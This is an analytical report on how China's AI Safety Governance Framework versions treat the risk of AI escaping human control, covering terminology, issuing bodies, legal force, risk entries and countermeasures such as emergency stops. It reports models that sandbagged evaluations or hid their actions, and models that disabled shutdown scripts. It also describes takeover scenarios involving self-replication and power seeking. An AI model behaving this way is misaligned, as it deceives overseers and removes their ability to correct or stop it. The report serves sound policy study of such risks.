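# Loss of human control in China's AI safety governance frameworks

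## Who writes China's AI safety documents and what "loss of control" means in them

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese guidance document that lists AI risks and proposes countermeasures. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first version in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. Most of the risks it lists would be familiar to regulators anywhere, such as biased outputs, leaked personal data, convincing fake video and easier hacking. All three versions also include the risk that AI escapes human control.

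The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), literally "losing control". In English-language writing on AI safety, loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Shikong* can mean that too, but Chinese officials also use it for a robot malfunctioning in a warehouse and for weapons knowledge reaching people who might misuse it. To judge how seriously China takes the risk of humans losing control of AI, a reader needs to know who writes these documents, what force they have, and which meaning of *shikong* a given line uses.

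### The bodies behind the framework

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The CAC guides work on the framework, which is published under the name of the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). The committee formally belongs to China's standards administration, but Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC, which probably better reflects whose priorities it follows.

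The bodies that organise the drafting have changed. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, organised it for the 2025 version, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. China set up the centre in 2002 to coordinate the response to network attacks, and it answers to the CAC. A year later, the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, named the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre instead of CNCERT/CC, without giving a reason. Both are also CAC institutions, so it would be a mistake to read the switch as a change of policy.

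Companies and universities also take part. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements to the 2025 version list leading research laboratories, universities and firms including Alibaba and Huawei, alongside the technical institutes closest to government. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, counts 26 institutes, universities and companies participating in the 2026 version. TC260's related draft guide to the safe use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), names among its drafters two of the big state banks, the emergency management ministry's data centre, CNCERT/CC, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group, Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine.

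The firms that would have to follow any later rules therefore help write the guidance that precedes them. A risk's inclusion in the framework shows that regulators, state laboratories and large developers were all willing to see it in print. It is much weaker evidence that the CAC would use its political influence to address the risk, or that Huawei tests for it.

### A technical document without legal force

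In its 2025 announcement, the CAC called the framework a TC260 technical document. No regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a client note from the law firm Haynes Boone, described the first version as non-binding but helpful guidance, and Geopolitechs compares it to a toolbox.

The framework does feed into more binding instruments. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework that the US standards institute NIST issued in January 2023, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Some evidence supports this. TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the first framework only four months after releasing it. The second version added principles for grading AI risks. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*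 (2025), a briefing from SESEC, Europe's standards liaison office in China, ranks this as one of the two most significant changes. Ten days after publishing the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

Sheehan and Singer also conclude that the framework is meant mostly for a domestic audience. The CAC released the 2025 version at China's own Cybersecurity Week and took a different AI initiative to the United Nations the week after, and the framework has a record of leading to Chinese standards. There is some evidence of a foreign audience too. TC260 publishes an official English text, and the first version was presented as a way to carry out Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. If diplomacy were the main purpose, the warnings about runaway AI might be little more than diplomatic courtesy. Sheehan and Singer's conclusion seems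 right, though the framework can serve both purposes.

Ranked by legal force, from strongest to weakest, the Chinese instruments are these:

1. Laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. China has no general AI law. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 gained an article on AI when the Standing Committee amended it in 2025. In July 2026 the state planning agency promised to speed up work on a dedicated AI Law, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a state engineering centre for industrial-control security.
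2. Administrative regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues. The nearest AI example is a provision on training data for generative AI in its regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025.
3. Departmental rules, which ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue. The interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, which cover chatbots that imitate people, took effect in July 2026, as 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心 reported in an earlier issue.
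4. Mandatory national standards (GB), technical requirements that companies must meet. One on labelling AI-generated content is in force. Another, on the safety of agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision), is at the drafting stage, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in a Hong Kong newspaper.
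5. Recommended national standards (GB/T), which are formally voluntary. GB/T 45654 of 2025 sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services.
6. Technical documents, such as the framework itself and TC260's practice guides.
7. Policy opinions, which set a direction for ministries and local governments. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, which 中国信息通信研究院's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report from a government telecoms research institute, credits with driving the adoption of AI across society, are the best known.

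The order of the last two is debatable. Neither is legally binding on companies, but a State Council opinion politically far outranks anything from TC260, because officials across the country have to show that they acted on it. Policy documents can also be more specific than the name suggests. The Standard reports that in May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and asks developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour.

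### *Anquan* and *kekong*

Two common words in these documents mislead English readers. The first is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security, or roughly, protection against accidents and protection against enemies. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the official English text, translates it inconsistently. The title has "safety", one heading has "safety and security risks", and a passage on emergency response mentions both "AI safety hazards" and "AI security threats". Mark translated the title as "AI Security Governance Framework", which is also correct. TC260's own name contains *anquan* too, translated as "security".

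Both the 2024 and the 2026 versions list foreign export controls, which can cut Chinese firms off from chips and software, among the *inherent* risks of AI, the category for flaws in the technology itself. This would puzzle an American AI safety researcher, but to a Chinese official a cut in chip supply threatens *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", just as a faulty model does. So a Chinese document, institute or budget line for "AI safety" may have nothing to do with AI escaping human control, and readers have to check the text to find out.

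The second word is *kekong* (可控), "controllable". Chinese planners were using it well before chatbots became a concern, especially for chips, operating systems and bank computers, where a controllable technology was one that a foreign supplier could not switch off or spy through. It is now used for AI in a set phrase. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026) reported that on 15 September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun promised to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". Two days later, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the site of China's national radio, attributed the same three adjectives to unnamed experts. A CNCERT/CC official whom China Daily quoted on the 2025 framework used "trustworthy" instead of "reliable".

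Officials repeat the phrase "safe and controllable" (安全可控) so often that its appearance is no evidence of concern about runaway AI. The word "controllable" can still have a precise meaning, which is usually clear from what it describes. In its opening pages, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses the stock phrase in a commitment to keep AI "safe and controllable". It later recommends regulatory sandboxes, whose risks it describes as controllable, meaning that the damage stays small if an experiment fails. A box on models that evade shutdown discusses "operational controllability" (操作可控性) together with whether people can interrupt a model. Of these uses, only the last is about human control of an AI system.

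### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

English-language writers on AI risk distinguish three things that Chinese texts often treat together. Misuse is when people use an AI system to do harm, as when a terrorist group asks a language model for help with a weapon. The model may be doing just what its user asks. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection on the use of AI by terrorists and criminal networks, examines cases of this kind. The 2026 framework divides misuse into mistaken use, abuse and malicious use (误用、滥用、恶用), but "misuse" is enough for most purposes.

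Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. TC260's closest term is "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期). The 2026 framework gives an example from industry reports, in which some models detected that they were being evaluated and, without being asked to, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better result. The engineers running the test could still have switched such a model off, so they had not lost control of it.

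Loss of control begins when that remedy fails. The same box mentions models that were told to shut down but rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. This was only a warning if an operator could then cut the power or revoke the model's access, but it would be loss of control if nothing the operator tried could stop the system.

Misalignment is the route to loss of control that most worries AI safety researchers, but misuse can also lead there. The 2026 framework describes attackers who build autonomous cyberweapons and let them spread. An attacker who could not recall such a weapon would have lost control of it even though it was working as designed. The drafters therefore have a reason to address the two problems together, as they do in the framework's fifth principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control", which covers both keeping AI under human control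 and preventing abuse and malicious use. As a result, how often *shikong* appears is a poor measure of how much the drafters care about misalignment.

### Three senses of *shikong*

As of the end of 2025, no official definition settled what *shikong* ("loss of control") means for AI. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the entry on the term in *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a bilingual glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). He reports that Chinese-language literature doesn't define the word for AI, and that writers treat it as the opposite of control. He takes control to require both a clear and accurate assessment of a thing and the ability to correct its course. In ordinary usage, he finds that *shikong* has two dimensions: the thing stops working according to set rules or human wishes,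 and people lose their ability to operate and manage it. A car with a jammed accelerator shows both, which may be why everyday Chinese doesn't separate them.

The frameworks use the word, or its official English equivalent, in at least three ways.

The plainest meaning of "loss of control" is a system failure. The 2024 text lists it with degraded performance and interrupted service as possible results of improper use or outside attack when AI is used in finance, energy, telecommunications and traffic. The 2026 text describes a single robot going out of control (单体失控) in a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles, and the fault spreading to the machines around it. These are engineering accidents that can kill people but that engineers can fix.

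The second sense concerns weapons. The 2025 framework lists *shikong* of knowledge and capabilities relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Its reasoning is that training data inevitably include some basic weapons science, and that a model which can also look things up makes this science easier to use. Extremists could then learn to design or make such weapons, and existing controls on them would stop working. In this sense, states lose control over dangerous technology, while the AI system still does as its user tells it. In the terms above this is misuse, and the 2024 framework classed it as misuse of "dual-use items and technologies". Part of the increase in mentions of "loss of control" between the two versions therefore comes from wider use of the term, rather than from greater concern about runaway AI.

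In the third sense, AI itself escapes human control. The 2025 framework, in a passage Li quotes, describes sudden leaps in machine intelligence after which AI systems gather resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The passage's heading uses *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), "breaking away from human control", instead of *shikong*, which the framework uses for the same danger in a principle on preventing risks that threaten human survival. Searching for *shikong* can therefore also miss relevant passages. Only this third sense matches what AI safety researchers mean by "loss of control", and the term has that meaning from here on.

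Both the 2026 framework and a Chinese white paper that Li cites use the term "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控) for agents, which is a borderline case between malfunction and the third sense. The white paper attributes it to a mismatched objective function, failures of resource management or drift as the system evolves. The first cause is misalignment, but the second could be an ordinary bug. A sensible test is whether an agent that strays then obeys a stop command. If it does, it has malfunctioned, but if it works around the command, the case belongs under the third sense.

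Li's own proposed definition doesn't draw this line. He considers an AI system out of control if it fails to run according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The first half covers every misaligned system, including a chatbot that anyone could switch off, and many systems that are merely broken. The second half is close to the English usage. He also suggests borrowing two tests from international law on when a state controls an armed group, which he argues apply to AI systems by analogy. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof of direct orders for the particular act. Using both tests would allow for degrees of control, since a developer might plan an agent's work in general without having ordered any one step. But lawyers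 devised them to decide whether a state must answer for what a group did, not whether it could have stopped the group, which is the question that matters most for AI.

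## Loss of control in the 2024 framework

The first version of the framework, released on 9 September 2024, has one sentence on AI escaping human control. It comes last in the list of risks, and the drafters paired it with a single technical measure. These are weak evidence that the drafters dismissed the risk, because the list is not ordered by severity and most other risks also got one measure. The wording of the sentence and the choice of measure are more informative.

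### Where the entry sits

In the official English text, TC260 divides AI risks into 13 inherent risks, which are flaws in the technology, and 13 application risks, which come from its use. Six of the inherent risks concern models and algorithms (opaque reasoning, bias and made-up answers, for example), four concern data, and three concern AI systems and their supply chains. Five of the application risks are in cyberspace, three are in the "real world", two are "cognitive" risks to what people see and believe, and three are ethical risks. A table at the end of the document pairs each of the 26 risks with countermeasures.

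The last of the 26 is "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It is the third ethical risk, after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order, and the only entry whose title places the danger in the future.

This is an odd place for loss of control. If a developer trains a system that pursues the wrong aims, the flaw lies in the technology, so a reader would look for it among the inherent risks, where the drafters did put foreign export controls. They gave no reason for their choice, but they may have followed convention. In April 2024 an industry alliance and CAICT, the government telecoms research institute, launched a safety benchmark with three domains: science and technology ethics, data security and content security. The benchmark included questions on AI "consciousness", such as whether a model has anti-human inclinations, according to *AI Safety in China*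 (2025), a review by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Of the three domains, those questions fit naturally only under ethics.

The list does not rank the risks either. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), the EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels with rules for each, while the Chinese text only identifies areas where risks could arise. An AI that seizes control from humans therefore has the same formal standing as the "information cocoon", in which a recommendation system shows people only more of what they already like.

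### What the entry covers

The entry is 32 words long in English. It describes a risk that fast-developing AI will acquire external resources by itself, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

Engineers could watch for resource acquisition and self-replication, since a model that rents servers or copies its own parameters to another machine will probably leave traces. Both also bear on control. For example, an operator who shuts down one copy of a model has not shut down the others. Seeking power is vaguer, because the framework doesn't specify whether it means access to more computers, influence over people or political authority. All three behaviours make an attempt to seize control more dangerous.

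Self-awareness is the only danger on the list that is a property rather than an action. There is no agreed test for it, and the other dangers don't depend on it. An ordinary computer worm, for example, replicates without being aware of anything. Including self-awareness makes the sentence sound a little like science fiction, which gives a sceptical official an easy reason to ignore the rest.

Replication and power seeking also appear in a statement that Chinese and Western computer scientists had agreed on six months earlier at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. Concordia AI lists the statement's five red lines as autonomous replication, power seeking, assisting weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. The framework covers weapons and cyberattacks in other entries. There is no evidence that it borrowed from the statement, but it clearly reflects many of the same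 concerns.

The 2024 framework left out deception by AI systems, although TC260 had raised it that February in a document on safety assessments for generative AI. The document asked providers to pay close attention to long-term risks including deceptiveness, self-replication and self-modification, according to *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), a talk by a member of Concordia AI. Deception matters for control because a model that hides what it is doing can pass a test it should fail.

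The most serious omission from the entry on loss of control is a cause. Most other entries explain how the harm comes about. They attribute bias to poor-quality datasets or the prejudices of the people designing the algorithm, and leaked secrets to staff typing internal data into a chatbot. The entry on loss of control cites only "the fast development of AI technologies". It doesn't mention training that rewards the wrong behaviour or goals that a developer has specified badly, which are common explanations for misalignment. The first of the 26 entries, on explainability, contains part of an explanation. It describes models so opaque that their outputs are unpredictable and hard to correct, which is close to describing a control problem, but the framework doesn't connect the two.

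The entry also has no capability threshold at which developers should start to worry, and no test for whether a model has reached it. This is less significant, because none of the other 25 entries has either.

### From risk to countermeasure

The closing table lists which of the framework's 21 technical measures address each risk. For loss of control, it lists only measure 4.2.4(b), under which AI systems in key sectors should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". Key sectors include government departments, critical information infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety and health.

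Emergency controls are worth having because they would help whatever had made the system go wrong, and a power company needs them for ordinary faults anyway. But this measure applies where customers use AI, not where developers train and test it, and a model that copied itself out of a laboratory might never have been used in a key sector. The framework also doesn't specify what the controls should be able to do, such as cut the power, revoke access or hand the work back to staff. Finally, the measure assumes that the system will respond to the controls, which is in doubt when an AI system resists its operators.

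The table lists only one measure for loss of control, but 17 of the 26 risks have only one, so the number is not a sign of neglect. The measure fits badly, however, because of how the framework is laid out. Each group of risks has a group of measures with a matching number, and the table never pairs a risk with a measure from another group. Because loss of control is classed as an ethical risk, it could get only the two measures for ethical risks, and the other one is about filtering data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination. If the framework had classed it with the risks from models and algorithms, it could have been paired with measures on explainability and secure development.

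The same habit produced worse matches elsewhere. The table pairs AI failures in finance, energy and transport with tracing the end use of AI to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction, though emergency controls are the obvious remedy. It pairs the use of AI to launch cyberattacks with protecting the model itself from tampering. A fair comparison between risks has to include the measures in the text as well as those in the table.

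The table's measures address weapons misuse better than they address loss of control. Two are listed for weapons misuse. Providers should limit their services to what the user's situation requires, removing features that people might abuse, and AI's end uses should become easier to trace. A third measure, keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, is listed only under two data risks but clearly serves the same purpose. The drafters had an account of how weapons misuse happens, in which AI reduces the skill a non-expert needs to make a weapon, and each measure interrupts that process at some point. They had no such account for loss of control, so it was much less clear where to intervene.

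The framework divides content risk, the risk that AI produces or spreads illegal, false or politically unwelcome material, among several entries. Four of them (harmful output, confusion about what is real, bad training data and "cognitive warfare") have nine different measures in total, but only about four of the nine deal with what AI systems put out. The others include protecting intellectual property and complying with rules on cross-border data.

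| Risk | Main measures in TC260's table | Other relevant measures in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | More explainable and predictable models |
| Weapons misuse | Limits on services and features; tracing of end use | Exclusion of weapons data from training |
| Content | Protection of models from tampering; truthful and diverse training data; detection of untruthful outputs; better tools for detecting AI-generated material | Labels on AI output |

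The table's column of broader governance measures adds little, because all 13 application risks share the same five: graded management of AI systems, traceability, training for safety specialists, public education combined with industry self-regulation, and international cooperation. The table lists explainability research and sharing information about incidents under inherent risks, although both would be useful against a system that nobody could control.

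### Provisions that bear on control

Several provisions outside the list of risks would help people keep control of AI, although the drafters don't present them that way.

Section 5.1 of the framework says the authorities should register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" have reached a certain threshold, along with systems in specific industries, and require safety protection throughout their life cycle. This is the only provision that depends on how powerful a system is, and runaway behaviour would presumably appear first in the most powerful systems. The framework does not specify the threshold. DLA Piper treats the passage as a proposal for future rules, under which only systems above the threshold or in the chosen industries would need official assessment and approval before release. Such rules would relax the existing regime, which the firm describes as requiring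 approval for all AI systems. The framework's English text mentions only registration and safety protection, so the approval requirement is the firm's inference.

Section 5.6 calls for research on transparency, trustworthiness and error correction in AI decision-making, to prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems". This is the closest the document comes to discussing misalignment. Section 5.7 calls for incident reporting, emergency plans and drills.

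One of the guidelines for developers asks them to come up with "effective and reliable alignment algorithms". It seems aimed at discriminatory or offensive output rather than misalignment, because the same sentence is about assessing bias and keeping "value and ethical risks" controllable. Other guidelines would be useful against loss of control whether or not they were written for that purpose. They ask developers to make sure that commercial versions of a model can revert to earlier ones, and to test regularly, including in sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a misbehaving model can do little damage. But the framework doesn't ask developers to test whether a model can replicate itself or resist being shut down.

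The clearest language on human control is in the guidelines for users in key sectors. A ministry or hospital should make sure that AI products "operate under human authorization and remain subject to human control". It should audit their controllability regularly, record when staff overrule an AI decision, and be able to switch quickly to people or older methods after an accident. These are sensible precautions against overreliance and malfunction, but they put the duty on the customer, who has the least insight into how a model was trained and little power to change it.

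Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from autumn 2024, found that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks", meaning dual-use misuse, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and AI becoming uncontrollable. This is right about loss of control, where even the useful provisions were written for other purposes. It is too harsh on weapons, since two of the technical measures name nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

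### Listing a risk and acting on it

The 2024 framework's sentence about AI seizing control from humans is good evidence that its drafters thought the risk worth listing, but not that they considered it a priority. Nobody outside China required them to include it, and they could have published a respectable framework without it. However, none of the framework's four governance principles mentions human control. In *Governance framework promotes AI security*, Qiu (2024) reported for China Daily that TC260 said the guidance would help create a "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" AI ecosystem. Controllability isn't among those aims, although it became the subject of a principle in 2025.

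The document also cannot show what the authorities enforce. Its entry on harmful content, like its entry on loss of control, has one ill-fitting measure, yet Sheehan and Singer observe that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Concordia AI reports that developers of public chatbots had to test their models on a bank of questions, give regulators access before release, and obtain approval from both provincial and national cyberspace authorities. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had been registered. The tests covered content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, and Concordia AI mentions none on loss of control.

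TC260's earlier work is another reason for caution. Ng noted that its February 2024 document, which named self-replication and deceptiveness, had no concrete testing requirements for them. The first draft of a national standard based on that document, in May, did not specify the long-term risks. Loss of control reappeared four months later in the framework, which carries less weight than a national standard. The draft plan of standards that followed included some that would address loss of control.

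## Loss of control in the 2025 revision

TC260 released the second version of the framework on 15 September 2025, at the main forum of China's annual cybersecurity awareness week. The new text keeps the overall structure of the old one, according to SESEC, and still warns that AI might compete with humans for control. The bigger changes are that it makes human control the subject of a governance principle, puts it first in a new appendix and proposes an emergency stop. It also includes a scheme for grading risks, which a developer might expect to show how serious a model's behaviour is.

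The drafters revised the framework after only a year because of breakthroughs "beyond expectation", according to its preface, as reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article. These were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and small, efficient open-source models, which made AI much easier to deploy. Better reasoning matters for loss of control because more capable systems are harder to supervise. The open-source models mostly raise the risk of misuse, since they give capable AI to people whom nobody supervises.

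TC260 issued the framework in both Chinese and English. Sheehan and Singer quote the official English, but the longer quotations in Jiang's article appear to be the newspaper's own translation. For example, the official text says that the value of labour is "diminished", while Jiang's article says "weakened". Such differences are harmless in a passage on jobs but could matter in the passage on AI escaping control.

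### A fifth principle

The 2024 framework's four principles called for prudent innovation, quick responses to risk, combined technical and managerial safeguards, and international cooperation. The 2025 version adds a fifth, which a Reuters report in Singapore's Straits Times translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Lin (2025), *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, summarised the principle's purpose as trustworthy applications that avoid "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development".

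Adding a principle was easy, since it sets no test or deadline and no company can break it. Still, loss of control is better placed in a principle than at the end of a list of risks. Officials who want to write a standard on shutting down AI systems, for instance, can now cite a general commitment in the framework, whereas in 2024 they could have cited only one sentence about something that might happen in the future.

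The principle's weakness is the gap between its two halves. "Trustworthy application" covers ordinary products, which most Chinese AI regulation already addresses. "Preventing loss of control", in Lin's summary, concerns threats to human survival. A model that hides its abilities from testers does not threaten human survival, and it may never reach the public as a product. A strict reader could therefore place it outside both halves, even though engineers can observe this sort of misalignment now. A more generous reading, in which preventing a catastrophe includes dealing with its early signs, makes more sense as policy, but the principle doesn't require it.

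Chinese commentators treated the principle as a major change. Jiang quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who thinks the framework's core objective moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

### The new class of derivative risks

The 2024 framework had two classes of risk, inherent and application. The 2025 version added a third, derivative risks, for the effects of AI on society at large. (TC260's English contents list for the 2026 version calls this class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.) Jiang's summary of the class includes falling demand for labour and the strain that computing centres put on electricity, land and water. It also includes emotional dependence on human-like products, the upending of traditional views on employment, childbirth and education, and AI that becomes self-aware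 and tries to break free of human control. Sheehan and Singer also mention damage to people's capacity for independent study and research, and new ethical problems in biology and genetics.

This class was added in 2025. Geopolitechs wrongly says that version 1.0 already sorted risks into three types, and it gives job losses, the electricity used by data centres, students losing their creativity and AI beyond human control as examples of the third. The contents of TC260's 2024 text show two classes, SESEC describes the third as a 2025 addition, and Jiang says it appeared then "for the first time". Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, gave the same history in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with China's state broadcaster. Geopolitechs seems to have applied the 2025 classification to the 2024 document. It also puts flaws in chips and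 software under application risks, although the 2024 text treats weaknesses in AI systems and their supply chains as inherent.

The 2025 revision moved loss of control into a new class of risks. The 2024 framework had already listed it, along with disruption of the traditional social order, among the ethical risks of application. The 2024 version also touched on employment, in what Sheehan and Singer call a "brief and ambiguous reference", but had no entry for the strain on electricity, land and water.

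The move makes sense if the framework sorts risks by who suffers, since a danger to all of humanity belongs with the effects on society at large. It fits badly if the aim is to identify who can act. Unemployment and water shortages build up slowly from the decisions of thousands of firms, and governments respond to them with policy. An AI system that escapes control starts as one developer's system, and whatever made it seek power probably went wrong in training. A flaw in training would normally count as an inherent risk, but the 2024 framework put loss of control one class away from inherent risks, and the 2025 version puts it two classes away.

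### A sudden leap in intelligence

The loss-of-control entry changed less than the text around it. The 2025 version warns that AI may go through sudden, unexpectedly large "leaps" in intelligence. The rest of the entry lists familiar risks, from acquiring resources and self-replicating to competing with humans for control.

The 2025 revision probably did not soften the warning about loss of control. In Jiang's translation, AI would be "vying with humanity for control", which sounds milder than the official English of 2024, in which it attempts to "seize control from humans". But Reuters, summarising the 2024 text, also has AI competing with humans for control, so the stronger verb looks like a translator's choice. The revision also expresses no more confidence that the danger is real. According to these reports, both versions say it cannot be ruled out.

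Adding the leap matters because it affects which precautions make sense. If AI abilities grow steadily, a developer can test each new model, notice worrying behaviour while it is still weak, and tighten controls before it becomes dangerous. If abilities jump, the first model to show any sign of trying to escape might also be the first that can, so safeguards have to be in place before there is evidence that they are needed.

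The drafters had some reason to take jumps in capability seriously. By Jiang's account, the preface says that progress over the previous year had exceeded expectations, and the entry on loss of control describes the leap in almost the same words. The drafters were extrapolating from progress that had just surprised them. But a reasoning model's solving harder mathematics problems than its makers expected does not show that it would try to acquire servers and replicate itself.

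The entry still doesn't explain why a more intelligent system would want power. People who worry about misalignment usually point to training that instils the wrong goal, and add that almost any goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and isn't switched off. The 2025 text mentions the leap but gives neither reason, as if a desire for power came with intelligence. If the cause is faulty training, developers can look for the fault, but if intelligence alone were the cause, the only sure prevention would be to stop making AI more capable, which no Chinese policy document proposes.

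### Human control and the emergency stop

The best new material on loss of control is in the appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI". Its first item calls for a human control system "at critical stages of AI systems" so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority" (official English version, quoted by Sheehan and Singer). Jiang reports that the appendix also calls for value alignment, meaning that an AI system's aims should match human values.

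Alignment concerns what a system tries to do, while human control limits what it can do without permission. Developers need both because they can't be sure that alignment has worked, and a control system protects them if it hasn't. Putting control first is therefore sensible, whatever the drafters' reasons.

Final decision-making authority is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though. It works well when an AI system proposes something and waits, as when software recommends a loan and a bank clerk approves it. But it assumes that the system submits its important decisions to a person and describes them honestly, and a misaligned system might do neither. A supervisor also has little chance to judge which steps are critical when an agent carries out hundreds of small ones in an hour. The sentence doesn't identify the critical stages or specify whether the user, the company or the state should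 have the last word.

The framework proposes "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations" in which ordinary supervision fails. On stock exchanges, a circuit breaker automatically halts trading once prices fall past a set limit. One-click control suggests that a person triggers the stop. An automatic breaker can act faster than any operator, but only on a signal chosen in advance, while a person can also respond to unforeseen problems if they notice them.

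This is a clear improvement on the unspecified emergency controls of 2024 because it at least describes a function, stopping the system. An engineer could build a mechanism to do that, and an inspector could test it.

For the stop button to work against a system that had escaped control, someone would have to decide what counts as an extreme situation. The button would have to act on something the system couldn't alter, such as its power supply or its access to computers, because a system able to change its own software might disable a stop command written there. It would also have to reach every copy, since the framework's scenario includes AI replicating itself. A developer's stop button couldn't reach a model that users had already downloaded. The leap in capability makes the automatic breaker harder to design, since engineers would have to choose its trigger for a system more capable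 than any they had tested.

The 2024 guidelines gave separate advice to developers, service providers and users. SESEC reports that the new version arranges its guidelines by stage of a system's life, and Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures across research and development, deployment, operation and use. They include ways to restore an earlier version of a model during development, checks on outside tools before deployment and logs during operation. Logs would help investigators work out what a misbehaving agent had done, and checks on its tools could limit what it was able to do. If developers follow them, guidelines that start with research and development are more likely to catch misalignment early than the 2024 advice to users in key sectors.

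### Counting entries and measures

Sheehan and Singer put the total at "nearly thirty risks", compared with 26 in 2024. The rise is modest for a revision that added a new class of risks, partly because it moved some existing entries. Sheehan and Singer don't break the total down by type. The published summaries name topics, and one entry can cover several topics, so the summaries support only a rough comparison.

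The summaries describe a single warning about loss of control, the leap scenario, but several about misuse and content. On misuse, Sheehan and Singer describe warnings about weapons knowledge and about criminals who use open-source models to train "malicious models", and Lin adds misuse of critical infrastructure and help with crime. On content, Lin mentions disinformation, Geopolitechs mentions the spread of deepfakes, and Wang, in Jiang's article, refers to harmful content and "cognitive confrontation", the use of AI to sway what people believe.

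| Risk | Topics named in the summaries | Measures named in the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons knowledge; malicious models; misuse of infrastructure; crime | Keep weapons data out of training; assess how flaws spread from open-source models |
| Content | Disinformation; deepfakes; harmful content; cognitive confrontation | Labels and watermarks on AI output; tracing of its origin; deepfake detection for government information and court evidence |
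| Loss of control | AI competing with humans for control | Human control at critical stages; value alignment; circuit breakers; one-click control |

By this count, loss of control has fewer topics than the other two, but unlike in 2024, it does not lack measures. The measures against misuse are weaker than they look, since assessing how flaws spread does little to stop a criminal who deliberately retrains a sound model. Sheehan and Singer rightly find the countermeasures for open-source models "unsatisfying".

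Counting measures also ignores how far each one has been implemented. Standards on labelling AI-generated content had already taken effect by October 2025, according to Sheehan and Singer, who expect content controls to keep their leading place in China's binding rules. Labelling therefore has force outside the framework, unlike a measure that appears only in an appendix.

Counting uses of "loss of control" would be misleading, because the weapons entry, which Sheehan and Singer quote, also uses the phrase for dangerous knowledge reaching extremists or terrorists. Jiang's translation of the entry includes the phrase "undermining existing control regimes", so "control" here refers to the international system that limits who can obtain such weapons. The entry therefore describes a misuse risk and belongs in the first row of the table.

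### Five grades of risk

The 2024 framework mentioned grading AI systems but didn't explain how. The 2025 version grades risks as low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious, based on three factors. SESEC gives these as the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application. Grading risks this way should allow more targeted safety measures.

The scheme works well enough for AI that is already in use. Software that helps run a province's power grid operates in a critical scenario and at a large scale, so it should rank high even if it isn't very intelligent. A chatbot that recommends recipes should rank low because it can do little harm, even though it might have millions of users. Officials could disagree about the exact levels and still agree that the grid software needs more attention.

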